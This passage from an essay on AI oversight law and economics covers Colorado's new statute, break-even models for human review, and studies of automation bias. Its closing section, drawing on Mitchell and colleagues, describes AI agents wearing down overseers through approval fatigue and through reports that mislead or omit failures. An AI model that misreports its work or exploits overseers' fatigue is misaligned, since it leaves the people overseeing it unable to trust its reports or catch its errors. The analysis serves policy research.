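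Colorado repealed its earlier AI law before it took effect and replaced it with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which covers automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

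The careful recruiter reads the top 60 CVs and a sample of the rest, and sometimes replaces the tool's candidates. If she reviewed every output this way, California's regulations would not apply, but Colorado's law probably would, because the ranking still affects who gets an interview. ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, confirms that Colorado has no general exclusion for human-reviewed decisions. It suggests that a firm might still argue that its system has no material influence if someone reviews every output alongside the inputs and exercises independent judgement. That argument could work if the reviewer forms her own view first, but it is much less convincing if she starts from a ranked list, because the law names ranking as a form of influence.

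Colorado lets people request "meaningful human review" after they receive an adverse decision, and its law defines this review in more detail than most. The reviewer must have training, the authority to override the decision, and access to the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output".

The law's weak point is that the firm has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", whereas the earlier law required it wherever it was technically feasible. ZwillGen thinks the new wording may let firms limit appeals when they make too many decisions to review individually. This could favor firms that have cut their human reviewers, since a lender that has dismissed all its trained officers might argue that review is impractical, which a lender that has kept them could hardly do. The state's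 attorney general must adopt rules on these rights by the start of 2027 and could rule out that argument.

Requiring human involvement only on appeal also affects how the first decision is made. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms need qualified staff to handle complaints about content moderation. Schwemer and Koivisto (2025) note in *A Warm Body in the Loop* that this implies everything before the complaint may be automated. They also doubt that later review is always enough to undo the harm. In hiring, for example, a successful appeal may come after someone else has taken the job.

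### Text that a human has reviewed

The AI Act mostly regulates AI according to its use, but a disclosure rule in Article 50 also depends on human involvement. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. It need not do so if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

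A local newspaper that uses AI to write 50 reports a day on council meetings could publish them automatically with a label, or have an editor review them and leave the label off. If it expects readers to avoid labelled articles, it has a reason to pay the editor. The reason is strongest if the newspaper already employs editors and accepts responsibility for what it prints, because it then needs only the editors' time to qualify for the exception.

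Article 50 does not specify how long an editor must spend on each text or what she must check, so she could skim 50 reports in half an hour. Editorial responsibility gives the newspaper some reason to check carefully, because it has to answer for a false report about a councillor even if the editor missed the mistake. A loan officer who signs a wrong refusal usually creates no comparable risk for the lender, because few rejected applicants find out that the score was wrong.

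### Which response each rule favours

A firm's benefit from using a human reviewer depends on how much the law requires when there is no reviewer, and on whether the reviewer's work exempts the decision from the law.

| Rule | What a firm gains by adding a real reviewer | Response the rule favours |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | It avoids a near-prohibition | A human in the loop, or a token reviewer if the firm expects no scrutiny |
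| UK Act of 2025 | It avoids notices and a procedure for contesting decisions | Full automation of ordinary decisions, with reviewers for people who object |
| Local Law 144 | It avoids an annual audit, if the tool's score is no longer the main factor | A lower weight for the score, or ignoring the law |
| California's regulations | It avoids notices, opt-outs and requests for information | A human in the loop, real or token |
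| Colorado's new law | Usually nothing at the first decision | Full automation at first, with reviewers for appeals |
| AI Act, Article 50, on text | It avoids a label | An editor who reviews quickly and a publisher who takes responsibility |

Where the table lists full automation, the rule permits it or gives little reason to avoid it, which is weaker than a push.

A strict test of meaningful involvement could still lead to some reviewers losing their jobs. Suppose the lender's officers glance at each file for twenty seconds, and a court decides that this is not meaningful involvement. The lender then has to satisfy Article 22 whether or not it keeps them. If it hired them only to stay outside the article, it may now dismiss them and rely on consent, moving back towards the level of automation it would have chosen without the rule. If it employed them because they catch some bad loans, the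 ruling does not reduce their value to it.

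## When is it cheaper to remove the human than to pay for real review?

Removing the human is cheaper when real review costs a firm more than the errors it prevents. That depends on the price of a reviewer's time, how often the AI is wrong, what a mistake costs the firm, and how many mistakes the reviewer catches. The European Commission estimated the price of a reviewer's time when it proposed the AI Act.

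### Estimates of the cost

In its 2021 *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the European Commission expected the user of a high-risk system to spend roughly EUR 5,000 to 8,000 a year on human oversight, depending on the use. The supplier would pay EUR 6,000 to 7,000 to make an average system, worth EUR 170,000, meet the other requirements. The Commission left human oversight out of its estimate of the total cost to the economy because users, not suppliers, pay for it.

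The *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which consultants prepared for the Commission, values an hour of work at EUR 32. At that rate, EUR 5,000 to 8,000 a year pays for 156 to 250 hours of oversight, or 36 to 58 minutes per working day. A lender with 100,000 loan applications a year receives about 385 per working day, so its overseer would have six to nine seconds for each. She would have time to monitor the refusal rate and look into a few unusual cases, but not to read every file.

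The estimate therefore fits a human on the loop. Over 100,000 applications, it comes to five to eight cents each, which gives the lender little reason to redesign its business. A lender with 2,000 applications would pay EUR 2.50 to 4 each if its system needed the same oversight, so small firms have more reason to avoid the duty. Some people told the consultants they might not produce regulated AI systems at all, to avoid the cost of compliance.

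The study also lists EUR 62,400 a year for "oversight". This is the wage of one full-time employee who keeps a company's quality management system up to date, and it doesn't include the cost of having people check AI outputs. The wage is also doubtful, since most of the experts at the consultants' workshop thought EUR 32 an hour was too low for AI specialists.

Nobody can yet measure what the AI Act's oversight duty costs, because firms do not have to comply until December 2027. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief based on 15 interviews and a workshop, names human oversight as a recurring concern and recommends updating the provisions on it. The interviews show that firms are worried about the duty, but they are a poor guide to what it will cost.

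### The break-even error rate

A simple model shows how the costs interact. Suppose the lender uses AI to decide on small loans. The figures are illustrative:

- A missed error costs the lender EUR 200, because it grants a bad loan or turns away a good customer.
- Real review costs EUR 3 per application and catches 60 per cent of the AI's errors. At EUR 32 an hour, the officer has between five and six minutes.
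- Token review costs EUR 0.30, or about half a minute, and catches 5 per cent of the errors.

Let *p* be the AI's error rate, *L* the cost of a missed error, *c* the cost of reviewing one case and *d* the share of errors the reviewer catches. The lender's average cost per application is *pL* without a reviewer and *c* + (1 − *d*)*pL* with one. Review is worth paying for when the losses it prevents, *dpL*, exceed *c*, that is, when *p* exceeds the break-even error rate, *c*/(*dL*). For real review, this rate is 3/(0.6 × 200), or 2.5 per cent.

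At an error rate of 2 per cent, removing the human is the lender's cheapest option, at EUR 4.00 per application, compared with EUR 4.10 for token review and EUR 4.60 for real review. At 5 per cent, real review is cheapest, at EUR 7.00, compared with EUR 9.80 for token review and EUR 10.00 with no human. The lender therefore has a financial reason to keep its officers only if its AI makes enough errors.

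In this model, token review is never the cheapest option unless a rule makes it so. It costs less than having no human only if the AI errs in more than 3 per cent of cases, and real review then costs even less. A lender that employs people to click "approve" is therefore probably doing so for some reason other than accuracy, such as legal protection.

The break-even rate falls sharply as errors become more expensive. If an error on a mortgage costs EUR 5,000 and the review still costs EUR 3, the rate is 0.1 per cent, and few AI systems are good enough for the lender to want to drop the officer. The officer's own mistakes raise the rate. If she wrongly changes 1 per cent of the AI's correct decisions, and each of these changes costs EUR 200, the break-even rate for small loans rises from 2.5 to about 4.1 per cent.

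The model includes only the lender's losses, but applicants also lose when the AI wrongly refuses them. If each error costs the applicant EUR 300 and the lender EUR 200, real review saves the two sides together more than it costs whenever the AI errs in more than 1 per cent of cases. Between 1 and 2.5 per cent, the lender will not pay for that review voluntarily, which is the economic case for requiring oversight. Below 1 per cent, a duty to review every small loan costs more than it saves, and legislators would have to justify it on other grounds, such as accountability.

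### What penalties change

An oversight rule changes the comparison by attaching a penalty to some options. The firm considers the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The table shows the lender's cost per application, in euros, at an error rate of 2 per cent.

| Expected penalty per application | No human | Token review | Real review |
|---|---|---|---|
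| None | **4.00** | 4.10 | 4.60 |
| 1.00 for having no human | 5.00 | **4.10** | 4.60 |
| 1.00 for having no human, 0.60 for token review | 5.00 | 4.70 | **4.60** |

Once the penalty for having no human exceeds EUR 0.10, token review becomes the cheapest option. Raising that penalty further does not change the quality of review, because firms can avoid it with a token reviewer. To make real review the cheapest option, the authorities must also impose an expected penalty of more than EUR 0.50 on token review.

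That may require a large fine. At EUR 0.50 per application, 100,000 applications a year come to EUR 50,000. If the lender has a one in twenty chance of getting caught in any year, the fine has to exceed EUR 1 million. The chance of getting caught is probably lower for token review than for a missing overseer, if Bauer is right about what regulators can easily verify.

The order in which authorities impose the penalties also matters. If they punished token review but not yet full automation, the lender would go back to having no human, at a cost of EUR 4.00. It would have chosen that without any rule, so the rule would not have pushed the lender toward automation, but would not have helped either.

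### Permanent rules and staged permits

A rule also affects how much a firm gains by developing AI that can work without people. Suppose again that the AI errs in 2 per cent of 100,000 applications a year, and that the authorities make sure any required review is real. Under a permanent rule, the lender gains nothing from AI that can work without reviewers, because it must keep paying them. Under a staged permit, the lender saves EUR 0.60 per application, or EUR 60,000 a year, once it qualifies to stop the review. If the required review costs EUR 5 and catches no more errors, each application costs EUR 6.60 during the first stage, and qualifying saves EUR 260,000 a year. A firm therefore gains more by qualifying when the required review costs more without catching more errors.

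Without a rule, this lender would have removed its reviewers at once. The permit only delays that, so these savings do not yet amount to a push towards full automation. A push is easier to find by starting with a worse system and asking what the lender would pay to improve it. In the next table, the lender can cut the error rate from 5 to 2 per cent, and it always chooses the cheapest option the rule allows.

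| Rule | Cost per application at 5% errors (EUR) | Cost per application at 2% errors (EUR) | Yearly gain from the improvement (EUR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 7.00, real review | 4.00, no human | 300,000 |
| Permanent rule, review costs 3 | 7.00, real review | 4.60, real review | 240,000 |
| Staged permit, review costs 3 | 7.00, real review | 4.00, no human | 300,000 |
| Staged permit, review costs 5 | 9.00, real review | 4.00, no human | 500,000 |

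Suppose the improvement costs EUR 400,000 a year. Without a rule, the lender would keep its reviewers and not make the improvement. If it had to pay for the EUR 5 review, it would make the improvement, obtain the permit and automate every decision. This is a push in the strict sense, and it arises only because the required review costs more than the one the lender would have chosen. A staged permit that requires the EUR 3 review gives the lender the same reason to improve its AI as having no rule.

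This push does not make decisions about applicants less accurate. If the original system has an error rate of 5 per cent and a reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors, 2 per cent of decisions are still wrong, which is the same as the improved system's error rate without a reviewer. More decisions would be wrong if the regulator granted the permit too early, so a staged permit depends heavily on the safety test.

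A permanent rule, by contrast, gives the lender less reason to improve its AI than no rule would, because the reviewers already catch most of the errors that better AI would avoid. It also removes the gain from autonomy only while firms believe the rule will last. A lender that expects the rule to end in three years may start preparing now to do without its reviewers.

### Why careful review costs more as AI improves

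So far the lender has always been able to buy the same care for EUR 3. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this price rises as AI gets better, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. An employer usually cannot see how carefully a reviewer thinks about a file, so it has to reward good results. But when the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who accepts everything gets almost the same results as one who checks everything. The employer therefore has to offer a very large reward for good results to make checking worth the reviewer's effort.

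Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalise the argument in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, the reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1. The AI errs with probability *p*, and she notices and corrects any error with probability *q*(*e*). The final decision is therefore right with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)). Her cost of effort, *c*(*e*), rises faster the harder she works.

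In their simplest case, *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2. Suppose the employer pays her a reward *R* for every correct decision. Extra effort raises her expected reward at the rate *Rp* and her cost at the rate *e*, so she works until *e* = *Rp*. To get an effort of 0.5, the employer must set *R* at 0.5/*p*, which is 5 when the AI errs in 10 per cent of cases and 50 when it errs in 1 per cent.

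Almost all of this money rewards the reviewer for the AI's work. With an error rate of 1 per cent and a reward of 50, she can expect 49.50 per case if she does nothing and 49.75 if she makes the effort. With an error rate of 10 per cent and a reward of 5, she can expect 4.50 and 4.75. In both cases, her incentive to make the effort is the extra 0.25, and the effort costs her only 0.125.

Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment must be at least *C*/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate and *C* is a constant that depends on the effort the employer wants. Random spot checks do not help if they only test whether the final decision was correct, because the AI will usually have been right in the checked cases too. Under more elaborate schemes, such as a bonus for a high average score, the payment may grow more slowly as the error rate falls. But if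 pay depends only on accuracy and the reviewer is risk-neutral, the payment must still grow at least in proportion to log(1/*p*). This lower limit doubles when the error rate falls from 10 to 1 per cent, whereas the limit for linear pay rises tenfold.

In the proof, pay cannot fall below zero. An employer that could charge the reviewer 50 for each error she let through would give her the same incentive at a modest expected cost, but few loan officers would accept such a contract. In the model, the employer also cannot observe her effort. A real lender can at least record how long she spends on a file and which documents she opens, though she can leave a file open without reading it. Yin and colleagues propose paying her for catching errors the employer has planted, known as sentinel cases, so that her reward no longer depends on how often the AI fails.

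A reviewer's effort also depends on how good she believes the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how workers' misjudgements of AI affect the care they take. In the simple case above, a reviewer might think the AI errs in 0.5 per cent of cases when the true rate is 1 per cent. She would then respond to the reward of 50 with an effort of 0.25, half what the employer paid for.

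*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can either do a task herself or hand it to the AI and check the output. The benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's failure rate, so it shrinks as the AI improves, while each hour of checking stays just as tiring. Under the paper's formula and default values, a worker who scores 0.5 on both measures of ability does some checking when the AI succeeds in 65 per cent of cases, and none once it succeeds in more than 87.5 per cent. Her choice is rational for her, but her employer may bear most of the losses from the errors she lets through. Huang and colleagues show that better AI can therefore make some workers less valuable to their employer. They also find that a small difference in ability can switch a worker from doing the whole task herself to delegating all of it, so an employer may get little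 warning of the switch.

Keeping reviewers competent may also become more expensive. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a worker who learns from the AI's failures and loses skill on cases the AI handles for her. To keep her skill, she must stay actively engaged in at least a share γ/(φπ + γ) of the cases, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the speed at which she learns from failures and γ the speed at which her skill fades. If φ is ten times γ, the share is 50 per cent when the AI fails in one case out of ten, and 91 per cent when it fails in one out of a hundred. By the paper's calculation, doctors in a radiology department would need to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from the AI, which would cancel most of the savings from using it. The requirement is lower if people also learn from checking correct outputs, but it still rises as the AI improves, unless they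 learn as much from a correct output as from a failure.

In the break-even model, removing the human saves more if the cost of real review rises as the error rate falls. Suppose the error rate of the lender's AI falls from 2 to 1 per cent. The value of preventing errors through real review then falls from EUR 2.40 to EUR 1.20 per application. If review still cost EUR 3, the lender would save EUR 1.80 per application by removing the human. If the cost instead rose in inverse proportion to the error rate, it would double to EUR 6, and the lender would save EUR 4.80.

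But higher pay does not always lead to fewer jobs. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) models investment projects in which people and AI do different tasks. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the firm has to pay her more to work hard. Better AI also changes where investors put their money, and in the model it can raise both workers' pay and the demand for their labour. A loan officer who only checks the AI's decisions is in a weaker position than these workers, who have tasks of their own.

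According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Bastani and Cachon expect firms to respond to the paradox by limiting or delaying their use of advanced AI, relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Firms could respond in any of these ways without an oversight rule, so the paradox is mostly part of a trend that would exist anyway.

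A rule that requires a reviewer stops the lender from removing her, but it does not oblige the lender to pay her enough to be careful. The lender can keep her on an ordinary salary and let her attention fade. Combined with the paradox, a mandate is therefore likely to produce token review, even if nobody at the lender intends it.

### Leaving only some cases to people

The lender has so far treated all applications alike, but it could have its officers review only some of them. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement, and not just a stage on the way to full automation, because AI improves predictably with more data, larger models and more training, but each improvement costs more than the last. Suppose the lender can pay EUR 50,000 a year for a system that saves EUR 150,000 in staff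 time, and would have to pay another EUR 1 million to make it accurate enough to save a further EUR 150,000. It would buy the first system and leave the remaining work to its officers.

Li and colleagues apply this reasoning to computer vision, using data on 420 tasks in 263 occupations and a survey of 3,778 experts on how accurately each task must be done. They find that firms developing their own systems would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11 per cent of the pay for such tasks, with most of the saving coming from partial automation. The share rises sharply if many firms use the same AI service, because they can split the development cost. Firms that adopt such a service would typically automate the large majority of the task and leave the rest to people.

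This last result matters for the lender, which would probably rent a scoring system or a general AI model from a company with many other customers. The lender would then bear only part of the cost of near-perfect accuracy, which weakens the argument for keeping people. The finding also does not show that review pays for itself, because the people in the model do the work that the AI cannot do economically and do not check its output.

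Even if partial automation is cheapest, the lender still has to decide which applications to leave to its officers. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this kind of choice in an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true or false. The AI, GPT-4o, gave each statement a probability of being true. If that probability is 95 per cent and well calibrated, accepting the AI's answer is right 95 per cent of the time. People who saw such confident predictions were right less often than if they had accepted the AI's answer, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. When the AI was unsure, people who saw its predictions were right more often than the AI would have been alone.

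The best policy was therefore to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and give people the rest. Showing them the AI's prediction on those cases added almost nothing. Agarwal and colleagues then tested five policies in a second experiment, and each performed within 1.6 percentage points of its predicted result. When a human had to decide every case, the best policy was to show people the AI's full assessment, though a simple three-level signal worked about as well.

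In a version of the paper from August 2026, they estimate what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. The best policy gives people a far smaller share of the cases than with the older model, though still a substantial one, and is only negligibly more accurate than full automation. The comparison leaves out wages, so a firm that had to pay the people would probably automate everything. However, the participants were members of the public, and an experienced loan officer with documents the AI has not seen might improve accuracy more.

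The lender can use the same principle. Suppose its AI marks 20 per cent of applications as uncertain and errs in 8 per cent of them, but in only 0.5 per cent of the others. The average error rate is 2 per cent, which is below the break-even rate, so reviewing everything costs more than it saves. Reviewing only the uncertain applications lowers the average cost to EUR 2.68 per application, compared with EUR 4.00 for no review and EUR 4.60 for reviewing everything. A duty to review every application would therefore cost this lender EUR 1.92 more per application than the arrangement it would choose by itself.

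These figures also show how the backfire argument could work. If a law required lenders with reviewers to have them check every application, but exempted lenders without reviewers, the lender could no longer review only the uncertain fifth. It would have to choose between reviewing every application at EUR 4.60 and reviewing none at EUR 4.00, and would dismiss its officers. The share of fully automated decisions would rise from 80 to 100 per cent, and the applications that most needed human review would no longer get it.

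Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR works this way. The AI Act's duty applies whether or not the lender employs loan officers, and it allows a human on the loop for the applications that no officer reviews. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to each decision separately, so the lender needs an exception for the 80 per cent it automates but gains nothing under that article by automating the other 20 per cent.

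## Do human reviewers catch the errors of AI systems?

Human reviewers catch some of an AI system's errors, but they also reject some of its correct outputs. In two medical experiments, doctors gave the right answer in between a fifth and two-thirds of the cases in which the AI was wrong, depending on the task and their experience. The loan officer in the break-even model caught 60 per cent of the errors. If she caught 20 per cent, her EUR 3 review would pay for itself only when the AI was wrong on more than 7.5 per cent of applications, instead of 2.5 per cent.

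### Automation bias and justified reliance

A reviewer who accepts almost everything may be doing her job well. If an AI is right in 98 cases out of 100 and she has no further information, accepting all 100 is the best she can do. Her reliance becomes automation bias when she accepts a wrong output despite having evidence against it. The override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change, does not distinguish justified reliance from automation bias, because a careful reviewer of a very good system and a careless reviewer of a poor one could both change 1 per cent of outputs.

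Researchers can measure how AI affects people's accuracy by having them judge the same cases with and without it. In one experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn ligaments in 200 knee scans, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, at least two weeks apart. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. The AI alone would have been right in about 91 per cent of cases, so clinicians using the AI were more accurate than either was alone.

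In 833 of the 8,000 assisted readings, the clinician got the diagnosis wrong without the AI but right with it. In another 132, the clinician was right without the AI but accepted its wrong diagnosis. These cases of automation bias made up nearly half of the mistakes clinicians still made with the AI. None of the clinicians interviewed afterwards thought the AI had misled them.

One cause of automation bias is that a good system rarely makes errors, so checking seldom changes the decision. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who sees an AI's score for a candidate and can either rely on it or make an effort to find out whether the candidate is good. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, and the effort subtracts *C* from that. She makes the effort only if the score gives a probability between *C* and 1 − *C* that the candidate is good. If *C* is 0.1, she checks a candidate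 with a probability of 80 per cent but not one with 95 per cent, although one in twenty candidates at 95 per cent is unsuitable. She checks everyone if the AI is useless, and a perfect AI never misleads her, so she makes her worst decisions with an AI somewhere in between.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also reviews research showing that people agree with an AI more often if they see its answer before forming their own, an effect known as anchoring. People also fall back on rules of thumb when they have too much to take in, and find it hard to switch to careful reasoning in the middle of a task. A recruiter with thirty seconds per CV is likely to rely on such rules and struggle to switch.

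Finally, reviewers lose skill at work that the AI does for them. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, which is that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in.

### Experiments with recruiters and doctors

Dell'Acqua tested his model on 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job. They had to select candidates by mathematical ability alone. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested people's maths, so he could check the recruiters' decisions. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, one that was right about 85 per cent of the time, one that was right about 75 per cent of the time, or no AI, and told those with an AI how accurate it was.

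Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds more, while those with the better AI took no longer than those without AI. The effect on accuracy is much less clear. Recruiters were right in 72 per cent of cases without AI, about 75 per cent with the weaker AI and about 74 per cent with the better one, and the difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. The weaker AI had a more noticeable advantage on a ten-point scale that also took account of recruiters' confidence, but this was only borderline statistically significant.

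Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points to a larger gap in the same results. Recruiters with the better AI would have been right in 85 per cent of cases if they had always followed it, but they were right in only 74 per cent. He also doubts that another experiment would find the weaker AI ahead, because the descriptions of the two systems given to recruiters differed by only a few words and a number. Recruiters also erred by trusting the AI too little, as well as too much. Those with the perfect AI, who knew that it was almost always right, still rejected about 15 per cent of its recommendations.

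In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
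| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists also did not follow about a fifth of the correct suggestions. Someone who accepted all 40 suggestions would have been right in 70 per cent of cases. By these figures, the inexperienced radiologists were right in about 62 per cent of cases and the very experienced in about 71 per cent.

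*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, cautions against applying the numbers directly to medical practice, because the AI was simulated. Its 30 per cent error rate was also high. Doctors would probably stop trusting a real product that erred so often, but they might check a more reliable one even less.

Experience also helped in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers saw nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 19 of 30 both with and without the AI. This is only tentative evidence that experts resist false alarms better, because the experiment had so few readers.

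Explaining an AI's output may do little to help reviewers catch its errors. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found in 2023 that systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. Accuracy still fell by about nine points when explanations accompanied the AI's predictions. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to interpret the output, but a provider could meet that requirement with a clear explanation and still leave the reviewer unable to spot the error.

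### Can overseers prevent discrimination?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied whether overseers prevent discrimination, one of the risks to fundamental rights that the AI Act's oversight duty addresses. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more for choosing applicants who had solved many sums or repaid a lot.

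About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

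Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the main problem was distrust of the AI, not automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI system. The generic AI influenced them enough to make their choices discriminatory, but they ignored it too often to benefit from its predictions. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override an AI.

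The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary of the experiment, says human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. It presents the findings as relevant to implementing the AI Act.

A hiring experiment at the University of Washington had a similar result. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, and their choices reflected the racial bias in a simulated AI's suggestions, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so no single suggestion was obviously wrong. A reviewer could notice the bias only by comparing many decisions, as the monitor of the employer's CV tool can.

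### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, in standard deviations), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research team. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.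 This may be because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Their update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI and uses AI agents to find and analyse the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that allow the comparison, they again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Combinations tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments could explain this.

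A firm deciding whether to remove its reviewers needs to compare the human-AI combination with the AI alone, not with whichever of the human or the AI is more accurate. If its staff are better than the AI at a task, removing them lowers accuracy. But as AI improves, there are fewer such tasks and more in which reviewers make the results worse. The estimate by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky for a 2026 model is consistent with this.

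The averages may not apply to every form of oversight. Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, accepts that studies consistently find that oversight does not improve performance, but objects that they generalise from highly stylised experiments. He argues that the law uses overseers in different roles, including as final decision-makers and as system operators. A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems in the 2024 analysis, so it provides substantial evidence about humans in the loop but little about humans on the loop.

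### What worked in breast screening

MASAI, a large trial in Sweden, used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. Ordinarily, two read every one. In the trial, an AI first gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could also use the AI's findings in their decisions.

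AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary screening, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do, and false positives did not rise significantly. Cancers found between screenings, which may include ones that radiologists missed, were 12 per cent less common with AI support. This result showed that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse than ordinary screening, but did not show that it was better.

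The trial most likely succeeded because the AI directed attention to the riskiest examinations and trained specialists still judged every one. It also reduced human work without full automation. A lender could copy this arrangement by having one officer read ordinary applications and two read the risky ones, though few lenders already have two officers read every file.

Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, avoided anchoring by having two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. The AI served as an independent third reader, and if its score was high enough, the examination went to a meeting of specialists even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading, but the design saves less labour because both radiologists still read every mammogram.

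MASAI compared AI-supported reading with ordinary screening by radiologists, not with AI alone, so it shows what the AI adds but does not settle whether the radiologists are necessary. ScreenTrustCAD tested AI as the only first reader. Karin Dembrower and colleagues reported in 2023 that the AI detected nearly as many cancers as two radiologists, 246 against 250, although the decision about which women to recall was still made in a consensus discussion. The first reading may therefore be easier to automate than the final judgement.

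### How AI agents wear down their overseers

An AI agent's work is harder to review than a score or a scan. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way firms build and use agents gradually makes people worse at overseeing them.

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to reorganise customer records and is also supposed to make sure it does no damage. The agent repeatedly asks for her permission to continue, and after enough harmless requests she stops reading them, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". If she tries to follow the work, the agent's plans, tool calls and intermediate results appear faster than she can read them. The agent's report may also be misleading or leave out a failure.

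Even experienced programmers sometimes take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passes automated tests. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that, because developers often train AI models on human feedback, careless approvals could reinforce behaviour that a careful overseer would have rejected.

Their paper is a position paper that relies on other researchers' studies, some of them preliminary or based on self-reports. It doesn't measure how many of an agent's errors overseers miss. Despite its title, it also doesn't claim that oversight rules push people out. Approval fatigue comes from the agents' design and the amount of work, and would arise even in a firm with no legal duty to supervise them.

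Mitchell and colleagues do not recommend removing the overseer either. They point out that agents can take costly or irreversible actions, and that developers cannot test every possible sequence of actions in advance. They want developers and employers to make oversight easier to do well.

### False legitimacy, or a case for removal?

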